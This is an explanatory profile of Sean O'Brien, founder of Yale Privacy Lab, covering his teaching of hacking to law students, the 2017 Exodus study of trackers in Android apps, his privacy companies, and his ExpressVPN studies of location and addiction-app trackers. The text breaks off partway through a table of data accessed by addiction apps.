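# Sean O'Brien, founder of Yale Privacy Lab: career, research and advocacy

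## Who is Sean O'Brien, and what has he studied and taught?

Sean O'Brien is an American free-software advocate, privacy researcher and cybersecurity teacher. In 2017 he founded Yale Privacy Lab, a research and teaching initiative at Yale Law School. He says the lab built its reputation on workshops in digital self-defence and had its biggest impact with research on trackers, the code inside phone apps that collects data about their users. He has also worked for several privacy companies, and since July 2025 he has directed the cybersecurity programmes at Bay Path University in Massachusetts.

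Free software is software that its users may run, study, change and share. "Free" refers to freedom, not price, although most free software also costs nothing. Its developers publish the source code, the human-readable text of a program, because people need it to study or change the program. Open-source software comes under similar licences, and the two together are usually called free and open-source software, or FOSS. O'Brien (2019) writes in *Teaching Privacy & Security via Free Software*, the slides for a conference talk, that "open source" is often just a business term for free software.

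Some of these licences contain a condition called copyleft, which requires anyone who distributes the work or a modified version to give recipients the same rights. O'Brien calls copyleft a "hack" of copyright because it keeps a work open using the same legal power that normally restricts copying. His examples of copyleft licences are the GNU General Public License, for software, and a Creative Commons licence, for texts and pictures.

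The lab is part of the Information Society Project (ISP), which the Yale Daily News describes as a group within Yale Law School that studies technology, law and society. Most of the record of O'Brien's jobs and titles, at Yale and elsewhere, comes from his CV and from short biographies that he probably supplied.

### From web servers to the law school

O'Brien earned both his degrees at the University of Connecticut. He has a BA in interactive digital media with a concentration in creative writing, and a master's in educational technology, for which he studied in 2007 and 2008. His CV gives the focus of the master's as "Command Line Literacy". The command line is a text window in which a user controls a computer by typing instructions, and ten years later O'Brien was teaching it to law students. His CV also lists professional certificates from executive-education programmes at MIT, Harvard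 and Stanford, and the CISSP, a security qualification he gained in January 2025. It lists no law degree, computer-science degree or doctorate.

He learned his technical skills on the job. From August 2001 to January 2013, he managed the website of the University of Connecticut's student financial aid office, running the servers and writing applications for them. In ExpressVPN's interview *The founder of Yale's Privacy Lab is worried by the coming age* (2020), he said he had cared about digital rights since he was 14, when he put the blue ribbon of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, on his first website. He came to security later, through work. Around 2008, he said, the web became much more hostile, and he was constantly fending off floods of junk traffic and patching holes in website software. In Bay Path University's *Meet Sean O'Brien, Director of Cybersecurity*,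 he said those years also taught him that protecting systems was as much a human problem as a technical one.

In January 2013 he moved to Yale as director of technology for the office that serves international students and scholars, a job he held until October 2018. He built web applications there and set up chat and video tools on open protocols. He was still in this administrative post, as a member of Yale's technical staff, when he founded the lab and taught his first law-school classes.

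In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents that exposed mass surveillance of phone and internet traffic. O'Brien was already giving community workshops in New Haven as part of a "free skool". He told ExpressVPN that the disclosures were a watershed, and that attendance and general interest "really skyrocketed" after them. In the same interview, he said Yale Privacy Lab later built its reputation on workshops like these.

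### Fellow, lecturer, scholar

O'Brien gives these dates for his connections with Yale:

| Dates | Role at Yale |
|---|---|
| January 2013 to October 2018 | Director of technology, international students and scholars |
| From 2013 | Research fellow, Information Society Project |
| January to June 2017 | Instructor, "Citizen FOSS: What Snowden Knew" |
| August to December 2017 | Instructor, "Cyber Freedom & Security" |
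| 2018 to 2019 | Lecturer in law |
| 2022, and 2023 to 2024 | Visiting lecturer in law |
| August to December 2022 | Instructor, "What is Web3? Blockchain & NFTs" |
| January to June 2025 | Instructor, "Artificial Intelligence: Creativity & IP" |
| To the present | Associate research scholar in law |

None of these posts is a professorship. A fellowship attaches a researcher to a centre such as the ISP but does not in itself confer membership of the law faculty. Many fellows earn their living elsewhere. For example, the CV of law professor David Thaw, Thaw (2021), lists an affiliated fellowship at the ISP since 2010 alongside posts at the University of Pittsburgh. Other fellowships run for a fixed term and lead to teaching jobs. The CV of Tiffany Li, Li (2026), lists a resident fellowship from 2016 to 2018, followed by faculty posts at other law schools. A lecturer, by contrast, is appointed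 to teach. O'Brien's lectureships were temporary and had gaps between them, while his fellowship was steady.

O'Brien most likely became an associate research scholar some time after August 2022, though the exact date is unclear. His CV lists that title and his fellowship in a single entry starting in January 2013. But the podcast Opt Out introduced him as a visiting fellow and former lecturer when he was working for ExpressVPN and the social-media project Panquake. His biography under the August 2022 course announcement, *A Lawfare Hacking and Cybersecurity Course* (O'Brien, Shapiro and Wittes, 2022), also gives his title as "Visiting Fellow".

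It is also unclear whether O'Brien is still an associate research scholar at Yale. His CV lists the post as current. Bay Path University, his present employer, described him as holding it in the present tense when it announced his appointment in *Cybersecurity and Privacy Expert Sean O'Brien to Lead Bay Path's Cybersecurity Programs*, and so does the biography on Tulane University's *Sean O'Brien* page, which lists him as a teacher. But Bay Path's faculty page, *Sean O'Brien, MEd*, includes the post in his work before he joined the university.

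The count of three sources against one for the CV is weaker than it looks, because the announcement and the Tulane biography share whole sentences and probably both come from one text that O'Brien wrote. The last Yale class on the CV ended in June 2025, a month before he took up the new post, so the appointment may have lapsed. Only Yale's records could settle the question.

### Teaching lawyers to hack

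O'Brien's first two law-school classes were about surveillance. "Citizen FOSS: What Snowden Knew", in the first half of 2017, introduced computer security through Snowden's 2013 disclosures. "Cyber Freedom & Security", that autumn, covered how mass surveillance and targeted attacks threaten freedom and security on the internet.

His next course, Cybersecurity (LAW 20310), was far more technical. He began teaching it in autumn 2018 with Scott Shapiro and Laurin Weissinger. Weissinger was later a cybersecurity fellow at the law school, according to *Hacking and Cybersecurity* (O'Brien, Shapiro and colleagues, 2023). Shapiro, a professor of law and philosophy, had studied computer science and run a computer company before he turned to law.

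Shapiro had already tried a different design, a class on cyber conflict that he taught with a law professor and a cryptographer. Half the students came from law and half from computer science, and each group was supposed to learn the other's subject. He told the podcast host Sean Carroll, in *Scott Shapiro on the Technology and Philosophy of Hacking*, that it was the worst course he had ever taught. Both subjects are technical, so at any moment half the room was bored and the other half confused. He decided to separate the two and teach a class on technology alone.

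O'Brien outlined the first course's thirteen weeks in his 2019 slides. Students began by assembling a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and controlling it through SSH, an encrypted connection for typing commands on a distant computer. In one early exercise, they typed a short command to reach a machine on the classroom network, entered the password "ThatWasEasy", agreed to trust the connection, listed the files and had to explain what they saw. The first three weeks also covered the parts of an operating system, the powers of an administrator, and rootkits, which are malicious programs that hide deep inside a system.

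Weeks four to six covered permissions and networks. Permissions are the rules that determine which users may read, change or run a file, and O'Brien presented them as a structural design for security. Privilege escalation occurs when an attacker who starts with an ordinary account gains an administrator's powers. The class also studied how computers address one another on a network, and then two ways to abuse this. One is to flood a target with traffic from many machines at once. The other is the man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone sits between two computers and reads or alters what passes between them.

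In weeks seven and eight, the students studied encryption. They learned about hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file, and about the difference between symmetric encryption, where one key both locks and unlocks a message, and asymmetric encryption, where a public key locks it and a private key unlocks it. They also worked through RSA, the classic asymmetric method, in detail. Its public key contains the product of two very large prime numbers. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but working out the private key requires the two primes, and no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from a large enough product in a reasonable time.

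The next two weeks covered anonymity and crime. Tor, a free network for anonymous browsing, wraps each message in layers of encryption and sends it through several volunteers' computers, so that no one computer can link the sender to the destination. Shari Steele, who led the Tor Project, came as a guest. Those weeks also covered ransomware, fraud, phishing and data breaches, including how data thieves use Tor.

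In weeks eleven and twelve the class asked why anyone should trust software. A browser trusts a website because of its certificate, and a computer trusts an update because of the repository it came from, but either can fail. O'Brien explained free software and copyleft at this point, since outsiders can check a program only if they can read its source. The students then attacked machines with Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made exploits. They escalated their privileges on a file server, went in through a known back door and installed a keylogger, which records every keystroke, on a remote machine. The last week covered threat modelling, which means working out what to protect, who might want it and where the weak points are.

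For the final project, each student had to hack a device or demonstrate an exploit. Some switched on a microphone remotely and listened to conversations. Others defaced websites or broke into Wi-Fi networks by trying long lists of likely passwords. Others forged digital signatures that relied on MD5, an old hash method so weak that two different files can share a fingerprint.

All of this ran on free software, according to the abstract of O'Brien's talk in *Program Sessions*, the programme of the free-software conference LibrePlanet. This was a matter of principle for O'Brien, who believes that privacy requires free software. The course and the lab also supported each other, since students with a privacy question could bring it to the following week's workshop.

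According to the slides, the course aims to help future lawyers engage better with policy and regulation. Shapiro said in a Yale Law School story, reposted by AccessCyber as *Meet the Law Professor Teaching Future Lawyers How to Hack*, that legal scholars can hardly talk sensibly about regulating an activity they cannot imagine. In a 2023 essay, which the Khaleej Times republished from the *New York Times*, he added that many of his students would go into government or into firms with technology companies as clients.

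The same essay gives a more interesting reason, which is that learning to hack shows the limits of technical fixes. Shapiro opens the course with the difference between code, which is instructions, and data, which is information. Computers store both as strings of ones and zeros, so an attacker can send code in place of data, for example in an email attachment that looks like a plain text file. Ruling this out altogether would require machines that can't run new programs, and those would not be modern computers. So Shapiro wants his students to look for remedies in law and economics, such as making companies liable for negligently insecure software. That conclusion probably carries more weight with students who have just broken into a server than it would in a lecture alone.

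The evidence that the method works is the teachers' own impression. Shapiro writes that his students are surprised by how easily they learn and how much they enjoy it, and that by the end of the semester they are cracking passwords and crashing servers. O'Brien gives a similar account in BusinessWest's *Cybersecurity Offers Promising Career Paths*. "We got them to do hacks on their own," he said, describing a lesson on strong passwords that included a demonstration of cracking a weak one. The article also credits the two men with co-founding a "cybersecurity lab" for law students, apparently separate from Yale Privacy Lab.

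### Oxford, Lawfare and the newer subjects

O'Brien also tutored on Cyber Security for Business Leaders, a remote class at Oxford University's Saïd Business School, as founding head tutor in 2020, tutor in 2021 and head tutor in 2022. He reports that every participant completed the class and that it had a net promoter score of 86, on a customer-satisfaction scale from −100 to 100. Both figures come only from his CV.

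O'Brien and Shapiro also taught the hacking course to a wider public through *Lawfare*, an online publication on law and national security. They taught it live on Tuesday evenings from 20 September 2022 for *Lawfare*'s paying supporters, and O'Brien and colleagues said that no programming experience was necessary. The syllabus closely followed the Yale one, including the week on chains of trust. The main change was that students practised on virtual machines, because they could not share a classroom network from home. These are simulated computers that run inside a real one and can be attacked safely. Two closing sessions reviewed the best hacks from a competition. More than 120 people took part remotely, by O'Brien's count, and in May 2023 O'Brien, Shapiro and Wittes (2023) began releasing the recordings free to everyone.

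In autumn 2022, O'Brien taught a class at Yale on blockchains, which are ledgers shared by many computers, and on "Web3", enthusiasts' name for internet services built on them. In the first half of 2025, he taught "Artificial Intelligence: Creativity & IP", on generative AI and intellectual property. The class covered text and image generators such as ChatGPT, Claude and Midjourney, as well as the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Copilot bears directly on his older interests because free-software licences, including copyleft ones, govern much of the public code used to train such assistants.

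O'Brien started at Bay Path as an adjunct, teaching three courses between April and June 2025, including one on privacy, ethics and digital rights. In July he became programme director for cybersecurity and computer science and an assistant professor, the first professorship on his CV. In June he had also begun teaching part-time about AI at work and in business, for Tulane and for the online college Campus.edu.

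His plans for the Bay Path programmes resemble his work at Yale, though many Bay Path students want careers preventing hacking, while the law students needed to understand it. In the interview that introduced him there, he told Bay Path University that students would "build and break" safely on virtual machines and on a cyber range, a training network for mock attacks, in Springfield. He also wanted more teaching on AI and blockchain security, more professional certificates, and practice in writing reports that executives can follow. He said two decades of running university systems had taught him how to stage an attack in a classroom without it reaching the campus network. Shapiro has since given the keynote at Bay Path's annual cybersecurity summit, where O'Brien interviewed him on stage. In August 2026 the university's faculty page still listed O'Brien as director.

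## What is Yale Privacy Lab, and what did its tracker research find?

Yale Privacy Lab started in 2017 and grew out of workshops O'Brien was already giving. He told the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) that he had been teaching activist groups in New Haven when acquaintances put him in touch with the ISP. He then began running workshops for the law school too. EFF describes the lab as the ISP's "practical implementation arm".

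Yale Privacy Lab's *Tracker Profiles*, the introduction to its published research, describes a volunteer effort driven by two co-founders, O'Brien and Michael Kwet, who was a visiting fellow at the ISP, although O'Brien is usually named as the lab's sole founder. In September 2017, Software Freedom Day's *Yale Privacy Lab*, the programme for a day of workshops, listed O'Brien as director and Kwet as coordinator. O'Brien told EFF that the lab had no grants and no direct funding from the school, though the ISP helped with printing and hosting events.

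Shapiro is not one of the two co-founders, so the "cybersecurity lab" that BusinessWest mentions is probably the law-school class.

O'Brien prefers to cover whatever workshop participants need, while similar events, often called cryptoparties, tend to work through a standard set of privacy tools. He draws on a long guide called Citizen FOSS, which adapts the software and some of the working habits that Snowden used. The lab also advises students, faculty and the school's legal clinics, which often deal with people at risk of surveillance.

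Some workshops taught people to run relays, the volunteer-run computers in the Tor network. The lab used FreedomBox, free software for running a private server at home, because it could set up a relay in about five minutes. If an institution did not want unfamiliar devices on its network, participants could practise on virtual machines. O'Brien advised getting people to use the Tor browser first, since this removes some of the stigma. The law librarians did this after some presentations from the lab, installing the browser on all their patron computers.

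The group also photographed and mapped cameras and other surveillance devices around New Haven. Kwet taught a session on this at the September 2017 event. O'Brien described the mapping to ExpressVPN as a fun activity that served "civic transparency".

### How trackers get into apps, and how a scanner finds them

Two months after that event, the lab published the research that made it widely known. It worked with Exodus Privacy, a French non-profit that had built a scanner for trackers. Trackers usually enter an app through a software development kit (SDK), a ready-made package of code that developers build into their apps.

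A developer who wants to earn advertising money from a free flashlight app can add an advertising company's SDK instead of building an advertising system, which would be far more work than building the flashlight. The SDK fetches the advertisements and sends data about the phone back to that company. IzzyOnDroid's *Exodus Privacy*, a guide to the scanner, points out that an SDK becomes part of the app and can access everything the app can. If someone lets a weather app read the phone's location, a tracker inside the app can read it too.

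Exodus began in late summer 2017, after a French news site reported that one tracker was in more than 50 popular French apps with 10 million users in total. The tracker was probably Teemo, which was at the centre of a scandal that year over the locations of 10 million French people. A small group on Twitter wondered about other apps, built a working scanner within days and then set up the non-profit.

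The Exodus scanner identifies trackers by the names of their classes, the units that make up an Android program. These names remain readable in the finished app, and each company normally starts its own with a distinct prefix to avoid clashes with other companies' code. For example, the class names of Flurry, an advertising and analytics SDK, start with "com.flurry.". Exodus uses such a prefix as the tracker's signature.

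According to Exodus Privacy's *εxodus static analysis*, the scanner downloads an app from Google Play, unpacks it and lists its class names with a Google tool. It then compares those names with each tracker signature it has, reporting a tracker as present if even one name matches and absent if none do. The test is quick and anyone can repeat it because the scanner never runs the app.

### What the 2017 study found

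According to The Intercept's *Staggering Variety of Clandestine Trackers Found in Popular Android Apps*, Exodus scanned more than 300 Android apps and identified 44 trackers. The lab investigated the companies behind them and published profiles of 25, which it announced on 24 November 2017. Fang (2017) reports in *Android's Watching You. Now You Can Watch Back* that more than 75% of the apps contained trackers.

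Tinder, OkCupid, the Weather Channel and a flashlight app called Super-Bright LED had six or seven trackers each. Spotify had four and Uber had three. The Intercept described what some of the trackers could do:

| Tracker | What it could do | Some apps that contained it |
|---|---|---|
| DoubleClick (Google) | Target advertisements by location and behaviour, across devices | Tinder, Uber, Lyft, Spotify |
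| Flurry (Oath) | Analyse how people use an app, sort them into profiles and place advertisements | Microsoft Outlook, Weather Channel |
| ScorecardResearch | Record web browsing and app use over time | AccuWeather, Weather Channel, Spotify |
| AppsFlyer | Detect fraud, identify devices and record which apps people install | Tinder, Super-Bright LED |
| Salesforce DMP | Match one person's devices and estimate when that person is asleep | OkCupid |

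O'Brien told The Intercept that people might expect Lyft, and perhaps Google, to track them, but not that other companies would receive their data. This matters most in apps that deal with intimate subjects. By 4 December, Exodus had reports on 511 apps, and Fang found advertising trackers in Planned Parenthood's period-tracking app and in Grindr, a dating app for gay and bisexual men. Fang worried that advertisements based on such data could reveal a pregnancy or someone's sexuality to anyone who glanced at the screen.

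The 75% figure applies only to the apps that Exodus scanned, but Gizmodo's *Study* applied it to the whole Play Store, which offered millions of apps. Exodus's sample of about 300 apps could represent the store if it had been random, but it included many of the most popular apps, which may well have had more trackers than average.

The researchers could analyse only Android apps because Apple's copy protection prevented them from scanning iPhone apps. But the lab noted that tracker companies advertised iPhone versions of their SDKs, so iPhone users had little reason to feel safe from tracking.

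### Fidzup and the sounds people cannot hear

One of the profiles describes Fidzup, a French company that tracked shoppers for retailers. The copy on Exodus Privacy's site has no byline, but the lab probably wrote it, since it wrote profiles that Exodus could add to its scanner. The profile covers Fidzup's investors, clients, products and privacy policy, and gives its signature, "com.fidzup.". Most of the text is quoted from Fidzup's marketing.

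Fidzup's early product used sound to locate shoppers' phones inside a shop. The shop's loudspeakers played signals that people could not hear, each carrying a code for a particular place, such as one department. If a shopper's phone had an app containing Fidzup's SDK, the SDK picked up the signal through the microphone and decoded it to work out where the phone was. The app could then offer a discount on polo shirts just as the shopper reached them.

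A later product used Wi-Fi and needed no special app. A sensor in the shop recorded an identifier from each phone that had Wi-Fi switched on. Advertisers could later recognise the phone and show its owner a banner for that shop in a game or news app. Fidzup advertised accuracy to within three metres and said it kept the data for 12 months.

The lab drew particular attention to the sound tracking. According to The Register's *Surprise*, the lab reported that Bottin Gourmand, a French restaurant guide, had located its users through loudspeakers in shops and shared the results with the apps of two other publications. O'Brien kept raising the subject, and O'Brien's 2019 slides introduce O'Brien as "the dude who won't shut up about ultrasonic spying via microphones".

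Other researchers had already shown the risks of this technique, called ultrasonic tracking. Arp, Quiring and colleagues studied three commercial systems in *Privacy Threats through Ultrasonic Side Channels on Mobile Devices* (2017). They explain that hidden signals can reveal where people are and what they watch on television, and can link the devices one person owns. *On the Privacy and Security of the Ultrasound Ecosystem*, also from 2017, describes an attack on Tor users in which a web page plays a hidden signal through the computer's speakers, and a nearby phone picks it up and reveals who is reading the page. The paper also proposes an Android permission that would let users block ultrasonic frequencies.

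Fidzup may have stopped using sound by the time the lab published its profile. Its spokesperson, Mathieu Vaas, told The Intercept that the company had not used inaudible tones for two years and now relied on Wi-Fi. Its website still had pages advertising the sound technology on 21 November 2017, but Vaas called them outdated. Exodus's scan cannot show whether an app listened for tones, because "com.fidzup." matches any code from the company. Exodus's page lists only eight apps that contained Fidzup.

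### What a signature can and cannot prove

The same problem affects every tracker in the study. A signature proves that the code is in the app, but not that it ever runs, and it doesn't show what the code sends. A contributor to *How to know if apps exchange data with other apps?*, a thread on the F-Droid app store's forum, writes that finding out requires reading the code or watching the app run. IzzyOnDroid explains that in France only researchers could legally decompile apps (turn them back into readable code), so Exodus didn't.

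The lab's profiles only partly make up for this. They are useful because tracking companies have to advertise their services to find customers, but their advertising may exaggerate what a product does or describe one the company has dropped. Fidzup, for example, said it had dropped its tones. O'Brien's 2019 slides also list network analysis, which examines the data an app sends, among the lab's methods, but the published count of trackers comes from signatures.

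Exodus Privacy (2024) acknowledges that the scanner can also miss trackers, since it finds only those on its list. Volunteers had to identify each signature by hand, and tracking companies often change their names. So more than the reported 75% of scanned apps probably contained tracking code, though probably fewer than 75% did anything alarming with it.

Crashlytics is the main reason for the overstatement. Developers use this Google SDK to learn why their apps crash, and The Register thought it relatively benign. Tom's Guide's *Hundreds of Android Apps Have Hidden Trackers* noted that many of the apps had only diagnostic trackers, yet the headline figure includes them alongside Tinder. There was still some reason to include Crashlytics because, according to Exodus Privacy's profile, it also offered analytics on an app's users and could identify the same person on different devices. A fairer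 headline would have given two figures, one for crash reporting and one for advertising.

The companies' replies to The Intercept provide some evidence that the scan could not. Google confirmed that its advertising platforms served ads on Android devices and iPhones and linked the information they collected to a persistent identifier. AppNexus, another advertising company, confirmed that its tracker collected advertising identifiers, phone types and IP addresses. It said that it could not identify users and that it kept its ad-serving records for at most 33 days.

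Oath said that only non-identifying information left Flurry's system. AppsFlyer pointed to its privacy policy and said it dealt with businesses rather than the public. Spotify said it took privacy seriously, and Uber referred reporters to its page on cookies. OkCupid and Teemo did not reply. None of the companies that answered denied that the trackers were in the apps, and the study looks sound on this point.

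### Google, F-Droid and the lab since then

The study received wide coverage, in more than 100 outlets worldwide according to O'Brien's CV on the site of his company, Ivy Cyber. The CV is the only source for that figure.

A week after the lab's announcement, Stanton and Heinichen (2017) announced in *Additional protections by Safe Browsing for Android users* that Google would show warnings on apps that collected personal data without consent. Under the stricter rules, an app that sent data unrelated to its purpose would have to disclose this prominently and get the user's agreement first. O'Brien and Kwet noted the timing in *Android Users*, an opinion piece in Wired, but thought the change did nothing to fix Google Play's basic flaws. The timing is weak evidence that the study influenced Google, because Google's announcement does not mention the study and a company of that size probably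 needs more than a week to prepare a new policy.

The study had a clearer effect on F-Droid, an app store that has distributed free software since 2010. In December 2017 the lab, Exodus and F-Droid issued a joint statement, F-Droid's *New Collaborations on Exposing Tracking*, which they wrote by email. According to a passage quoted on Boing Boing's forum (2018), Exodus and the lab were building tools to find trackers automatically, and F-Droid would merge its efforts with theirs. F-Droid's reviewers adopted the Exodus scanner. They also run the apps to observe their behavior, which covers some of what the scanner misses.

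In their January 2018 opinion piece, O'Brien and Kwet told Android users to leave Google Play for F-Droid. A co-author of the *Android Hacker's Handbook* replied in The Parallax's *To stay safer on Android, stick with Google Play* that this was "incredibly bad advice for most consumers". To install F-Droid, most people at the time had to switch on a setting that allowed apps from any source, including malicious websites. The reply also cited 2012 research that found malware in 0.02% of apps on Google Play and 0.2% to 0.47% of apps on alternative stores.

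The point about the setting was a good one. The malware figures are less persuasive, because they cover alternative stores in general, and F-Droid accepts only apps whose source code is public. O'Brien and Kwet were mainly concerned about trackers, which Google Play permitted, while their critic was mainly concerned about malware, which Google was trying to remove. F-Droid was probably the better choice for someone who disliked being tracked, installed only well-known apps and was careful with the setting.

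The collaboration continued for at least three years. In *εxodus ETIP*, Steiner (2020) reports that the lab, F-Droid and others had made Exodus's database the shared collection of tracker signatures. A search of tracking companies' websites had just added more than 50 services to it. O'Brien conducted his 2021 app studies as part of his work at ExpressVPN.

There is little sign of new research from the lab since then. In March 2025, Yale Privacy Lab announced on Bluesky that it had redesigned its website and was updating all its training materials to deal with growing surveillance. Most of its posts through November 2025 shared other people's work or O'Brien's comments to the press, on subjects such as the data that Google collects from old Nest thermostats. None announced a study comparable to the one in 2017, and the lab has had little visible public activity in 2026.

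## What did he build and investigate at privacy companies?

O'Brien moved into the privacy industry in October 2018, when he left his administrative job at Yale, and he has worked there alongside his teaching ever since. His CV gives these dates:

| Dates | Company | Role |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 to May 2019 | Purism | Director of business development |
| June 2019 to June 2025 | PrivacySafe | Founder |
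| December 2019 to May 2020 | IVPN | Managing editor, "The Privacy Issue" |
| September 2020 to September 2021 | ExpressVPN | Principal researcher, Digital Security Lab |
| September 2021 to July 2023 | Talk Liberation | Chief security officer |
| May 2022 to July 2023 | Tari Labs and Yat Labs | Open source lead |
| April 2023 to the present | Ivy Cyber | Founder and chief executive |
| July 2023 to September 2024 | Talk Liberation | Chief technology officer |
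| January 2025 to the present | GeoRisk Solutions | Senior expert, cybersecurity |

O'Brien worked on sales and partnerships at Purism, which makes laptops and phones that run free software. He also worked for IVPN and ExpressVPN, which sell virtual private networks (VPNs). A VPN encrypts a customer's internet traffic and sends it through the seller's servers, which hides the sites visited from the customer's internet provider and the customer's IP address from those sites. For IVPN, O'Brien founded and edited a publication of long articles and guides on cybersecurity. At ExpressVPN he set up a research lab, and the lab's two app studies are the best-documented work of his company career. ExpressVPN later added a note to its 2020 interview saying that he has "moved on", without giving a reason.

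Talk Liberation, in Iceland, was developing Panquake, a social messaging service built on a blockchain. O'Brien managed its security and later all of its technology, and he lists launching a link shortener, Panquake Me, among his results. At Tari Labs and Yat Labs, two blockchain companies, he ran a programme for outsiders to report security flaws, which by his count led to more than 300 fixes.

### Bringing the cloud back home

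PrivacySafe began as an alternative to cloud storage. O'Brien wrote on its Product Hunt page that people in his classes and at Yale Privacy Lab workshops had asked him where they could store data without being spied on, and that the device was his answer.

The device, PrivacySafe Vision, was a pocket-sized computer with its own storage that sat in the customer's home or office. PrivacySafe promised in its launch announcement that the device would encrypt files locally and that nobody else could read them unless the owner shared the keys. O'Brien wrote on Boing Boing's forum that owners could keep the device on their local network, give it an ordinary internet address or reach it through Tor. The device also scanned files for malware, stored passwords and handled Bitcoin payments.

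A fire or a failed drive can destroy files stored only on a single box at home. PrivacySafe therefore offered a subscription, PrivacySync, that copied the data to off-site data centres. This put the files back in the cloud, presumably still encrypted, so the main advantage over ordinary cloud storage was that the customer held the keys.

Some of the marketing overstated the product. A sponsored post, Boing Boing's *PrivacySafe* (2019), called the device "the anti-cloud" and promised Bitcoin payments without fees, "forever!" When a reader objected that Bitcoin itself has fees, O'Brien replied that the payment software charged none, but he conceded "a bit of puffery".

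The full device cost $299 and a development kit $199. O'Brien sought $500,000 on the crowdfunding site Indiegogo, but PrivacySafe raised $2,213 from nine backers. The company then switched to selling directly from its website and promised to honour existing orders. O'Brien told ExpressVPN in January 2020 that the development kit would start shipping the following month, but there seem to be no public sales figures.

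### The later apps, and what "zero-knowledge" means

PrivacySafe, which Ivy Cyber develops, is now mostly software. The suite that Ivy Cyber publishes on GitHub includes an address book, text and video chat, a replacement for email and a shared drive, and runs on Windows, macOS and Linux. There are also free web tools, including a private file locker and StickTock, which shows TikTok videos without TikTok's app. The company still sells hardware. According to an undated Ivy Cyber newsletter, the first Launchpad Pro tablets shipped in September, probably in 2025.

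Ivy Cyber's *Privacy Policy* (2025) describes the subscription services as "zero-knowledge", which means that only the user holds the encryption keys. The app encrypts each file on the user's device before uploading it, so neither the server nor a thief who copies its disk can read the file. If the user loses the key, the company can't recover the file. Zero-knowledge services are different from the "zero-knowledge proofs" used in cryptography, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else.

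Encrypting the files does not hide who is using the service. Ivy Cyber says it aims to delete server logs containing IP addresses within 90 days, and the addresses of registered users within 12 months. It keeps paying customers' stored data for 36 months by default, but deletes free users' data after nine months at most, so anyone whose only copy of a file is in a free account could lose it.

Ivy Cyber says it publishes all of its client and server code, and its GitHub page has 27 repositories. Anyone with the skill can therefore check whether the apps encrypt files before uploading them. Checking that the program people download was built from that code is harder. The company provides checksums, but these only show that a download matches the file the company posted. The core library and the server are adapted from older code built on 3NWeb, a set of open protocols that O'Brien was already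 using in the 2019 devices.

An independent audit could examine both, but none seems to be public. The privacy policy mentions regular audits but doesn't name an outside auditor. User numbers don't seem to be public either. Ivy Cyber's *About Us* page mentions six web apps, international teams of customers and shipped hardware, but gives no figures for them. Users have to trust the company on most of this or read the code themselves.

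Ivy Cyber also sells courses. In October 2025, it advertised an eight-week course in surveillance defence, taught by O'Brien and John Kiriakou, the company's chief operations officer. Kiriakou is a former CIA officer who publicly confirmed that the agency had tortured detainees and later spent nearly two years in prison. He taught students to notice people following them, while O'Brien covered encrypted communication and digital forensics.

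A later version of Ivy Cyber's team page also lists O'Brien as deputy director of the Free Software Foundation, the organisation behind the GNU General Public License. His CV does not include that post, though the CV may be older.

### Investigation Xoth

O'Brien's first large study at ExpressVPN, *Investigation Xoth*, came out in January 2021. It covers SDKs that collect the location of Android phones. He conducted it with Esther Onfroy of the Defensive Lab Agency, using the Exodus scanner and manual analysis. The study is named after a fictional intelligence group in a Cory Doctorow novel.

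The investigation started with Muslim Pro, a prayer app with at least 50 million downloads. In November 2020 the news site Motherboard had reported that a company called X-Mode got location data from apps like this one and sold it to contractors, through whom it reached the US military. Apple and Google then banned X-Mode's SDK from their app stores.

The known signature for X-Mode was "io.xmode". O'Brien found another, "io.mysdk", in a demonstration app for X-Mode's SDK, and used it to find many apps that nobody had previously connected with the company. He also observed network traffic in which X-Mode apps and servers exchanged settings for beacons, small Bluetooth transmitters, often in shops, that help an app pinpoint a phone's location. Unlike a signature, the traffic shows that some of the code was running, though not which users' locations X-Mode collected.

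In total he found location trackers in 450 apps, which people had downloaded at least 1.7 billion times. They included 64 dating and social apps, 10 religious or cultural apps, and 42 messaging apps, some of which imitated Telegram or WeChat. He identified the signature of another location tracker, Quadrant, while examining a weather app that had featured in a Norwegian investigation, and then also found it in Muslim Pro.

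O'Brien compiled the list of 450 apps by starting with ones that had well-known privacy problems and working outward, keeping only those in which he found trackers. The study therefore can't show how common location trackers are on Google Play, and the finding that 44% of the apps contained X-Mode applies only to this collection. The number of downloads also isn't the number of people tracked, since one person may download several of the apps, or download one before its developer adds a tracker.

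The finding about the ban is more useful. O'Brien identified X-Mode's code in 199 apps, and 90% of them were still on Google Play. The other 10% had disappeared from the store, though CPO Magazine's *Data Brokers Continue To Use X-Mode Location Tracking in Spite of Ban* took the figure to mean that they had removed the code. Some of the apps that remained could have dropped X-Mode in a later update. But only about half of the other 251 apps were still listed, so there is little sign that Google singled out X-Mode's customers for removal.

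X-Mode's code listed five other companies as beacon providers and enabled them by default, but ExpressVPN described their relationship with X-Mode as unclear. CPO Magazine also reported that X-Mode was passing data to the five, a stronger claim than the evidence supported.

Three years later, in January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement that barred X-Mode and its successor, Outlogic, from selling or sharing sensitive location data, such as records of visits to clinics and places of worship. The order covered data sales, which a scan of app code can't detect.

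### Ten apps for people recovering from opioid addiction

The next study began when Jonathan Stoltman, director of a research group called the Opioid Policy Institute, became worried about privacy in addiction apps and asked O'Brien to examine some. ExpressVPN published *Apps for opioid addiction treatment and recovery* in July 2021, with the institute and the Defensive Lab Agency as partners. Researchers from Yale and lawyers from the Legal Action Center gave feedback. The ten apps studied had about 180,000 downloads in total.

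This time O'Brien and Onfroy went further than looking for signatures. They used software that draws "call graphs", maps of which parts of a program call on which others. A call graph can show, for instance, that code from the video company Zoom asks the phone for a list of its installed apps. This ties a particular company's code to a particular kind of data:

| Information | Apps that accessed it | Some companies whose code could read it |
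|---|---|---|
| Mobile carrier and similar details | 8 | Branch, Amplitude, Microsoft |
| Advertising ID, which lets advertisers recognise a phone across apps | 7 | Google, OneSignal, AppsFlyer |
| Location | 7 | Facebook, Google, Stripe |
| Phone number | 5 | Learnium, Zoom, Stripe |
| IMEI and IMSI, which identify the phone and the mobile subscription | 3 | Segment, Localytics, Stripe |
| IP address | 3 | Branch, AppsFlyer, Mixpanel |
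| List of installed apps | 2 | Zoom, Stripe |

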